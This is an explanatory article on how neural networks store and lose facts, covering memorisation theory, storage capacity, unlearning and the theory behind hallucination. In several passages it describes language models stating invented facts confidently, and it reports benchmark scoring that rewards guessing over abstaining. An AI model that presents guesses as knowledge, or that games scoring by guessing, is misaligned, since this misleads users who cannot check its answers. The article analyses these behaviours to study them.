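# Does forgetting make neural networks more reliable or less?

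## What does it mean for a neural network to store a fact, and to forget it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn many facts about the world as they learn to predict text. They also lose facts, sometimes as a side effect of ordinary training and sometimes because a developer removes them on purpose, for instance to get rid of private data. How much harm this does depends mostly on how the model responds when someone asks for a missing fact.

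Birthdays are a good test case because nobody can work one out by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A user cannot tell from the replies alone whether the network once stored the date and lost it or never stored it.

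Suppose a model held an obscure chemist's birthday and later training destroyed it. If the user pastes in the chemist's biography, the model can read the date there, so the loss does no harm. Researchers call this an open-book question; in a closed-book question, the model has only its weights to draw on. It may then abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to guess. Or it may give a wrong date in the same tone it would use for a correct one. That is a hallucination, a false statement that a model makes as if it knew it to be true; some researchers prefer the word confabulation. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, and they note that others use it for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt.

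Much of the disagreement about forgetting comes from switching between two meanings of "reliable." If it means answering many questions correctly, losing the birthday makes a model less reliable unless a supplied text makes up for the loss. If it means that users can trust the answers the model does give, the loss does harm mainly when the model invents a date instead.

### Weights, loss and gradient steps

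A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. For a single prediction, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

The chemist's birthday shows what the numbers mean, if one treats the day and month as a single prediction:

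- A model that puts 90% on the right date has a loss of about 0.1.
- A model with no information, which spreads its bets evenly over 365 days, has a loss of $\ln 365$, about 5.9.
- A model that puts 90% on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of about 8.2.

Confident error therefore costs more than plain ignorance, at least by this measure.

For each weight $w$, the gradient $\partial L / \partial w$ gives the rate at which the loss $L$ would change if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

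$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step a huge number of times on different batches of text. Each step shifts many weights a little rather than storing the chemist's birthday in a single location. The network uses the same weights for other texts, so later steps on unrelated material can interfere with its recall of the date.

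Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used loss to track when a model learned facts. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate and five other attributes, and measured its loss on those attributes in sentence patterns that training had not used for that person. The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then plateaued at that of an ideal model that has the general statistics but no information about any individual. The model began to link particular names to particular dates and places only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

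Their set-up offers a workable definition of a stored fact, which is one that the model predicts, in unfamiliar wording, better than it could from general statistics alone. Forgetting is then a rise in the loss back to the level that general statistics alone would give. The loss can also rise above that level, in which case the model favors wrong answers.

### Where a transformer keeps its facts

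Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) process each position separately and contain about two thirds of the weights.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward layers work roughly like a store of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer computes

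$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\, V$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one position. Each row of $K$ is a key, a pattern to compare with $x$. The function $f$ turns each match into a strength, typically by setting negative matches to zero. Each row of $V$ is a value, a push towards certain next words, and the output is the sum of all the values weighted by the strengths.

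To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the training passages that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as phrases that end in a time range or text about television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key only about 3.5% of the time, though this is still far above chance. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it, so the layers don't behave like a lookup table with one row per fact.

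*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example of how a name brings up a fact. A layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into one internal signal, and the weights attached to that signal add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts when given prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward layers load many attributes of the subject onto the last token of its name. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then travels to the end of the prompt, where attention uses it to extract the matching attribute, "Apple". Blocking attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%. The researchers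 saw the extraction step in about 70% of predictions, so their account leaves a fair number unexplained.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes studies that probe and edit feed-forward layers as strong evidence that facts are stored there. But in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg call the view that specific layers hold specific facts simplistic. They took 2,000 facts for each of two models with 8 billion weights and searched for the smallest chain of layers that still produced the right answer. The chains averaged about six steps in one model and eight in the other, and often skipped layers. For roughly four facts in five, a different chain also worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use these backup routes. If they do, a model may still be able to retrieve a fact after one layer is damaged.

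A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures dropped to 11–12%. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the weights have lost the fact. Most experiments on forgetting measure answers, so researchers can mistake a fact that is hard to recall for one that is gone.

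### Reciting, knowing and generalising

A model that has "memorised" that Paris is the capital of France may only be able to reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" because that string was in its training data, which is called verbatim memorisation. Or it may have factual knowledge, which it can state in wordings it did not see in training, so that it also answers "Which city is France's capital?" or corrects someone who names Lyon. Zucchet and colleagues use the same example to distinguish the two.

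To test for verbatim memorisation, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, feed a model 64 tokens of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the next 48. Testing for factual knowledge requires changing the wording, as Zucchet and colleagues did with their biographies.

A model generalises when it behaves correctly on cases that were not in its training data. If it is told that Oster is the capital of an invented country, Velia, it should work out that a person in Oster is in Velia, without having stored any fact about either place. But no rule leads from "France" to "Paris", or from a chemist's name to a birthday. Merullo and colleagues therefore place facts between recitation and reasoning. The model must have stored the specific fact, but the fact isn't tied to one sentence.

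This matters because a model might lose one of the three and keep the others. Losing the ability to recite a newspaper article word for word need not make any answer false, and it helps with privacy and copyright. Losing the facts in the article could make answers false. The facts most at risk are probably those in the long tail, which each appear only once or a few times in the training data. Whether accuracy depends on storing such single examples, and how much room a network has for them, are separate questions.

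### Four ways to lose a fact

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

A weight that the training text keeps pushing on can hold its size against the shrinkage, while one that served only a sentence from long ago tends to fade. (AdamW, a widely used training method, rescales the gradient term but shrinks the weights in the same way.)

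Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually so that the network needs less memory and computation. Engineers choose the weights that score lowest on some measure of importance, often their absolute value. But a weight that has little effect on average may still be important for one rare fact.

Overwriting happens when new training changes weights that old facts relied on. It usually happens during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The new loss doesn't penalize the model for losing facts that are absent from the new data. Zucchet and colleagues found that training their model on facts about new people quickly corrupted what it had stored about the earlier ones.

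Unlearning deliberately removes chosen information from a trained model. The developer picks a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to leave intact. Removing the old answer does not determine what the model will output instead.

### Measuring reliability

Every answer to a factual question is right, wrong or an abstention, if one sets aside partly right answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share on which it declines. For the hallucination rate, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, divide the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get right:

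$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

It estimates how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one. Other sources use the phrase to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which can be a very different number.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct. A calibrated model may still have very little information. A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to every date for the chemist's birthday is perfectly calibrated but useless as a source of birthdays. Its low confidence is still a good signal for abstaining.

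Ten invented questions show how the measures come apart. The model starts with five right answers, two wrong ones and three abstentions.

| What happens | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 40% | 71% |
| Loses a fact, abstains on it | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Loses a fact, invents an answer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 57% |
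| Loses a fact and an error, abstains on both | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 17% | 80% |
| Loses nothing, guesses instead of abstaining | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Accuracy is 40% in all three cases of forgetting, but the number of false statements ranges from one to three. When the model forgets a fact and an error together, its accuracy falls but its remaining answers become more trustworthy. Guessing raises accuracy, because one of the three guesses happens to be right, but it also doubles the number of false statements and makes the model's answers less trustworthy.

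A lower hallucination rate after forgetting is not, by itself, evidence that a model makes fewer false statements. When the model abstains on the lost fact, it makes the same two false statements as before, but its hallucination rate drops from 40% to 33% because the lost fact increases the denominator.

Real models differ in the same ways, though this example compares two separate models rather than one model before and after forgetting. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% incorrectly, because it abstained on 52%. A scoreboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher. It would also reward guessing, since, as OpenAI points out, a blind guess at a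 birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

The gap was still there in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Google's new model, against 63% and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is 7 or 8 false answers per hundred questions for Argon and about 19 for Astra. Artificial Analysis' combined score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was almost the same for both, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Argon is probably the better choice for someone who can't check each answer, though someone who can might reasonably prefer Astra.

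More knowledge can also come with more guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Argon's successor gained 10 points of accuracy on a revised version of the test, reaching 58%, but the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%, or from about 2 false answers per hundred questions to about 5. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model and a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

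## When does accuracy depend on memorising single examples?

Accuracy on questions like the chemist's birthday depends on memory. Good image classifiers also memorise a lot, even though tasks such as recognising birds in photographs have patterns to learn. This conflicts with the textbook view that a network that memorises individual photographs has "overfitted" and will do worse on new ones. Feldman (2019) notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that good image classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, even on tasks where they get only 50–80% of new images right. The same training methods can fit over 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after researchers have replaced every label with a random one.

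### The long-tail argument

In Feldman's explanation, a class like "bird" is a mixture of many kinds of example, such as different species, birds close up or against the sky, and birds in the open or behind leaves. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so some appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples. The only example of such a kind is called a singleton.

Suppose that a learner can't reliably label a kind of case from other data, and that only one of its $n$ training examples is of that kind. It can either fit this singleton or treat it as noise. If the kind makes up about one in $n$ of all cases, treating the singleton as noise leads to errors on other cases of that kind at test time. If the kind is far rarer, another case will probably never turn up, and fitting the singleton gains nothing. The learner can't tell these situations apart from a single example, so it can't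 fit the useful singletons without also fitting the useless ones.

In a version of one of Feldman's examples with $n = 1{,}000$, half of all cases come from 500 kinds, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, the training set contains about 184 singletons from the first group and 500 from the second. The 184 represent 18.4% of all future cases, and the 500 represent only 0.05%. If there are two equally likely labels, a learner that ignores singletons and guesses will get half of these cases wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error. To avoid that, it has to memorise all 684 singletons, even though the 500 from the second group add almost nothing to its accuracy.

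The general result, for averages over many possible datasets, is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{singletons not fitted})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind of case, given that it appeared exactly once in training. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are singletons, and each one that the learner doesn't fit costs about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, ignoring the singletons adds about 7 points to a lowest achievable error of about 15%. The cost depends on there being kinds with a frequency near $1/n$. Without them it almost disappears, however many singletons the data contain.

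To say whether a network has memorised an example, Feldman compares training with it and training without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{predicts label } y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{predicts label } y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ in the training data, correct or not. In the invented cases below, researchers train 100 networks with each photograph and 100 without it.

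| Photograph | Training label | Predict it, trained with | Predict it, trained without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White swan on a lake | swan | 99 | 97 | 0.02 |
| Black swan from above | swan | 95 | 20 | 0.75 |
| White swan, wrongly labelled | goose | 90 | 2 | 0.88 |

The ordinary swan scores close to zero because the model can learn to classify it correctly from the other swans. The black swan and the labelling error both score high, so a high score doesn't mean that memorising the example is useful.

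### Removing the memorised images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image data. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so for every image they could compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain without each example in turn.

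On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The 0.8-point gap is consistent with the theory but modest.

The theory also predicts that many test images depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which training on a memorised image raised the chance of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet they found 1,462 such test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training image. They then removed the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

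The researchers picked those images for their sensitivity, so a large drop on them is unsurprising. Their share of the overall loss is more informative, because they account for nearly all of it, 2.38 of the 2.54 points. The strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in one session, so part of the benefit of memorisation is an artefact of how people collected the images. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these were between different photographs that happened to look alike.

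### Memorising details that turn out not to matter

These results concern memorising labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which an accurate learner must also store almost everything about the training examples that are the only ones of their kind, including details irrelevant to the answer.

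In one task, each example is a list of $d$ yes-or-no features, and the learner has to say which group a new example belongs to. Each group fixes the values of a few features and leaves the rest to chance. A learner with many examples of a group can see which features stay the same and drop the others. With only one example, it can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep all of them. Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy on $n$ training examples must store an amount of information about them that grows in proportion to $n \times d$, most of it irrelevant. In another task, meant as a simple stand-in for language modelling, the learner sees the start of a random string and must predict the next symbol in a different, noisy copy of that string. It has to store nearly all of any string it has seen only once.

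The researchers also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of the first type and tried to reconstruct the singletons from the classifiers' outputs. They recovered over 97% of the bits on average. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise concludes that learners must memorise data when there are many binary features and a single relevant sample.

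The proofs assume that nothing learned about one group helps with another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. This assumption probably matters a good deal for facts. A language model trained on thousands of biographies can learn that the date in "was born on 3 July" differs from person to person while the words around it stay the same. It could then remember a person's birth date without remembering the exact sentence that stated it.

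### Evidence from language models

Researchers have applied the with-and-without score to language models under the name counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines it as an average over many models trained on random subsets of the data. Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so most recent evidence is less direct.

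One way to limit memorisation during training is differential privacy, a formal guarantee that adding or removing any one training example would barely change the resulting model. This caps the memorisation score. Feldman cites early results in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on images of handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on images of house numbers. The drop was larger on the more varied images, as the theory would suggest.

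*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a language model that Google trained with such a guarantee from the start. Tests detected no memorised training text, but the model was less capable than comparable models without the guarantee. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma's factual accuracy, measured as the share of correct claims in each generated text, with that of Gemma3-1B, an ordinary model of similar size. In texts on AI, the average share was 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma3-1B. In texts on science, it was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma3-1B. At least half the claims were correct in 27% of VaultGemma's texts on AI, compared with 47% of Gemma3-1B's.

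The direction of the difference fits the long-tail theory, and the errors are false statements rather than abstentions. But the two models differ in more than the privacy guarantee, and the scores don't separate rare facts from common ones. The much older GPT-2, which had no privacy guarantee, scored only 27.7% on AI topics, so limits on memorisation are not the only thing that affects accuracy.

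*Memory Dial* (2026) instead strengthened memorisation during training. On a test of everyday cause and effect in Turkish and Chinese, the strongest setting raised accuracy by nearly 8 points on items the model had seen and by 0.8 points on items it had not. This is compatible with Feldman, because memorising an example should only help with related cases, and the unseen items may not have been closely related to any the model had seen. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help with new combinations of them.

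### When the rare example is wrong

Feldman's argument is strongest when most rare examples are correctly labelled. If a wrongly labelled photograph belongs to a common kind, a model can learn the right label from the other examples, and memorising the error can do harm. A singleton is the only example of its kind, so its label can't be checked against others. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable at training time. Feldman shows that fitting a singleton still improves expected accuracy as long as its given label is more likely to be right than any other label. The expected benefit is proportional to the difference in probability between the given label and the most likely alternative. Where errors are common, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular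 Long-Tail* (2025), memorising them may make a model worse.

In the example with 1,000 training cases and two labels, memorising the singletons raises accuracy by about 8 points if 95% of their labels are right, and by less than 2 points if 60% are right. It lowers accuracy if fewer than half are right.

Questions about birthdays are different because they have so many possible answers. Suppose that only one in ten of the rare birthdays in the training text is true. Memorising all of them would still raise accuracy on those questions from about 0.3%, the rate for guessing, to 10%, but nine out of ten answers would be false. A model that had forgotten them and abstained would get none right and make no false statements. Feldman's theory doesn't allow abstaining, since the learner must label every case and every error counts the same. It therefore shows that a model which doesn't memorise the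 tail will give fewer right answers, but not that it will give more false ones. Kalai and colleagues use the share of singletons to derive a separate bound on false answers.

### How much a network can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts fit into a network's weights. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. They drew each person's attributes at random, so they knew exactly how much information those attributes contained. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). All of a person's attributes together took 47.6 bits.

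They then worked out from the loss how much of this each model had stored, counting only the tokens that state facts and ignoring the wording around them:

$$\text{bits stored per person} = \log_2 S - \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

$S$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes and $L$ is the loss summed over a person's attributes. A model with no information about a person scores zero, and one that predicts everything perfectly scores 47.6. After adding a similar term for names and dividing by the number of weights, they found that the score peaked at about 2 bits per weight across model sizes and never exceeded 2.3. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Models with no feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits per weight, so attention layers can evidently store facts too.

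Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, in varied wording, to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight. When uninformative text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, models stored about 20 times less of the useful material at 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. Rare facts in real training data may appear once, amid a great deal of other text, so 2 bits per weight is a very optimistic figure for them.

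Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every string contained 704 bits and there was no pattern to learn. They measured the information stored about each string as 704 bits minus the length to which the trained model could compress it. As they added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

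The two studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token of a string that the model only has to reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, which their models could also use to answer questions, and some of those models' capacity presumably goes to language. Training time may also contribute. A dataset near the capacity of one of Morris and colleagues' larger models was repeated tens of thousands of times, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that too few exposures lower measured capacity. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much.

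Neither number applies to all networks. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small two-layer transformers that had to memorise random labels, and measured only about 0.785 bits per weight.

Estimates for real collections of facts vary even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data. But lack of space may not be the main problem for the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that frontier models had encoded rare facts only about 5 points less often than popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones. Space is more likely to limit smaller models. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, point out that facts without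 a pattern compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which tend to take priority because they do more to lower the training loss.

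## Does limited memory make a model invent facts?

A model with no room for the chemist's birthday could output "I don't know". Two theories give different reasons why it may give a wrong date instead. According to the older one, even a model that could store its whole training text would make false statements about people the text never mentioned, so limited memory isn't the cause. According to the newer one, a model makes false statements even when its training text contained every fact, because it has too little memory to distinguish the facts from plausible falsehoods.

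### People the training text never mentioned

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) deals with facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Its argument starts from the old statistical problem of estimating from a sample how much that sample missed.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, one about a chemist and one about a mayor. Statisticians call the probability that the next such statement from the same source will be about somebody new the missing mass. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, which here is two in ten, or 20%. This works because if you remove one of the ten at random and treat it as the next statement, its subject is absent from the other nine only if it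 is the chemist or the mayor. Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows.

Suppose the share is also 20% in a very large text. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up in the source about that often, on average. To be calibrated here, it has to leave about 20% of its probability for birthdays that were not in its training text. It has no information about which of 365 dates is right for a new person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. A model that only repeated its training text would make no false statements, but it would put all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of the source, so its calibration would be off by 20 percentage points.

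Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions, and to training text that includes some "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that are singletons, $E$ is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays) and $\delta$ is the miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model, 100 million examples and a singleton share of 20%, this works out at no less than 18%. They also prove that some training method produces a calibrated model that does almost as well as the bound allows, which in this example means an error rate of at most 20.1%. Abstentions don't count as singletons, so the bound is lower for text in which people often admit that they don't know.

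Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. Half the statements are true ones from the source and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts as true any statement to which it gives more than a certain small probability. The proof shows that a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this set. In the birthday example, a model that accepts only the birthdays it has seen wrongly rejects a fifth of the true statements. Its error rate on the whole set is therefore 10%, and doubling that gives 20% again.

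A model will probably become calibrated during its initial training, because miscalibration is easy to correct. If the model's likelier statements have too much or too little probability as a group, multiplying those probabilities by one factor would lower the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The bound therefore applies mainly to base models, which have had only the initial training. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise answer "I don't know". Later training can move a model towards this behavior, though tests that reward guessing work against it.

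### Can a model avoid this by being badly calibrated?

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how often the records repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. A rate this far below the singleton share is consistent with the bound because the models with more singletons were also worse calibrated.

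They then deliberately made some models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. The repetition concentrated probability on facts the models had already seen and cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried.

So miscalibration can help, but only if it is the right kind. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define "innovation" as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that doesn't innovate can't hallucinate. They prove that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, if true statements are rare among the unseen ones and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen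 statements puts most of it on false ones. If it instead concentrates that probability on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones, so it almost certainly picks false ones.

An unseen birthday has at most a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so their bound implies that, with 95% probability, at least 94.5% of the model's innovation falls on false statements (a calculation from their formula). Under the same assumptions, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the training text grew, which left open whether enough text would eliminate hallucination. The new bound doesn't depend on the amount of text, so more text helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

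The experimental support is weak. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a human and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. But this test mostly catches garbled text rather than false facts.

A calibrated model that has forgotten a birthday is in the same position as one that never saw it. It spreads its probability over all the dates, so a date drawn from that spread is nearly always wrong. But the theory doesn't explain why a model would forget a fact. Kalai and Vempala note that titles of academic articles usually appear many times in a large text, in publication lists and indexes, so the missing mass for them should be small. Language models were notorious for inventing article titles anyway. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity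 as one possible cause, since a model's weights have to store a great deal besides titles.

### Membership testing with limited memory

Guo and Li study a model that has seen all $n$ true facts and may treat every other claim as false, which they call a closed-world assumption. The model judges each claim, such as "the chemist was born on 3 July", by giving it a score between 0 and 1. The true claims are a small random selection from a vast number of plausible ones, and the model has a limited number of bits to record which ones are true.

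Computer scientists call this task membership testing, and they often use a data structure called a Bloom filter for it. Suppose a web browser needs to check addresses against a long list of dangerous sites. A Bloom filter keeps a row of bits, all starting at 0, instead of the addresses themselves. To add an address, the program computes a few positions from it and sets those bits to 1. To check an address, it computes the positions again and checks that those bits are all 1. An address on the list always passes, even if the row is too short for the list. Most other addresses fail, but some pass because addresses on the list happen to have set the same bits. These false alarms become more common when the row is too short.

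The memory needed for accuracy is easier to see in another scheme, similar to one that Guo and Li use in a proof. The scheme has a huge supply of rules, each of which assigns every claim one of eight codes as if at random. It searches for a rule that gives code 0 to every true fact, then accepts any claim to which that rule gives code 0. A false claim still has a 1-in-8 chance of being accepted. A random rule has a $1/8^n$ chance of working for all $n$ facts, so the search has to cover about $8^n$ rules. Recording the chosen rule takes $\log_2 8^n = 3n$ bits, or 3 bits per fact. Each further bit per fact halves the share of false claims accepted.

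Guo and Li prove a general limit for scores of any sort. As true facts become a vanishingly small share of all claims, the least memory that a model needs per fact approaches

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x) \log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

where $\mu_K(x)$ is the share of true facts that receive score $x$ and $\mu_N(x)$ is the share of false claims that do. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if facts and falsehoods get the same spread of scores, and it grows as the two spreads separate.

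They then ask which scores make the best use of limited memory under the usual training loss, also called log-loss. A true fact with score $x$ costs $-\ln x$, and a false claim with score $x$ costs $-\ln(1-x)$. There is a single best solution:

- Every true fact gets the same score, $x^*$.
- A fraction $q$ of false claims also gets $x^*$.
- All other false claims get 0.
- The memory cost is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits per fact.

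Roughly, this is because giving a true fact a score of 0 would incur an infinite loss, so the model must score every fact above 0. It can safely give 0 to every false claim that its memory rules out. It can't distinguish the remaining false claims from facts, so it gives them the same score.

In the best solution, the model is equally sure of the facts and the falsehoods it confuses with them, so a cautious user cannot separate the two with a confidence threshold. If the threshold is below $x^*$, the model accepts all the facts along with a fraction $q$ of the falsehoods, and if it is above $x^*$, the model rejects everything.

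Guo and Li describe the shared score as high confidence, but whether it is high depends on how much weight training gives facts relative to falsehoods. If $\lambda$ is that relative weight, the loss for a given $q$ is lowest at $x^* = \lambda/(\lambda + q)$. With 3 bits per fact and equal weights, the shared score is 0.89. If falsehoods had a thousand times the weight of facts, it would be under 0.01, and a sensible threshold would make the model reject every claim, true or false. Facts and falsehoods would still overlap, but the overlap produces confident errors only if training puts enough weight on recognising facts.

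### Losing precision and giving up whole facts

The result changes if the model only has to accept or reject each claim. Rejecting a true fact then counts as one mistake instead of an infinite loss, so the model can give up some facts to save memory. If it rejects a share $a$ of the true facts and accepts a share $b$ of the false claims, the least memory per fact is

$$(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{b} + a\log_2\frac{a}{1-b}$$

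The figures below are calculated from this formula, not measured. The last column applies the percentages to the 364 possible wrong dates for each person's birthday.

| Memory per fact | True facts accepted | False claims accepted | Wrong dates accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | All | 12.5% | 46 |
| 1.5 bits | All | 35% | 129 |
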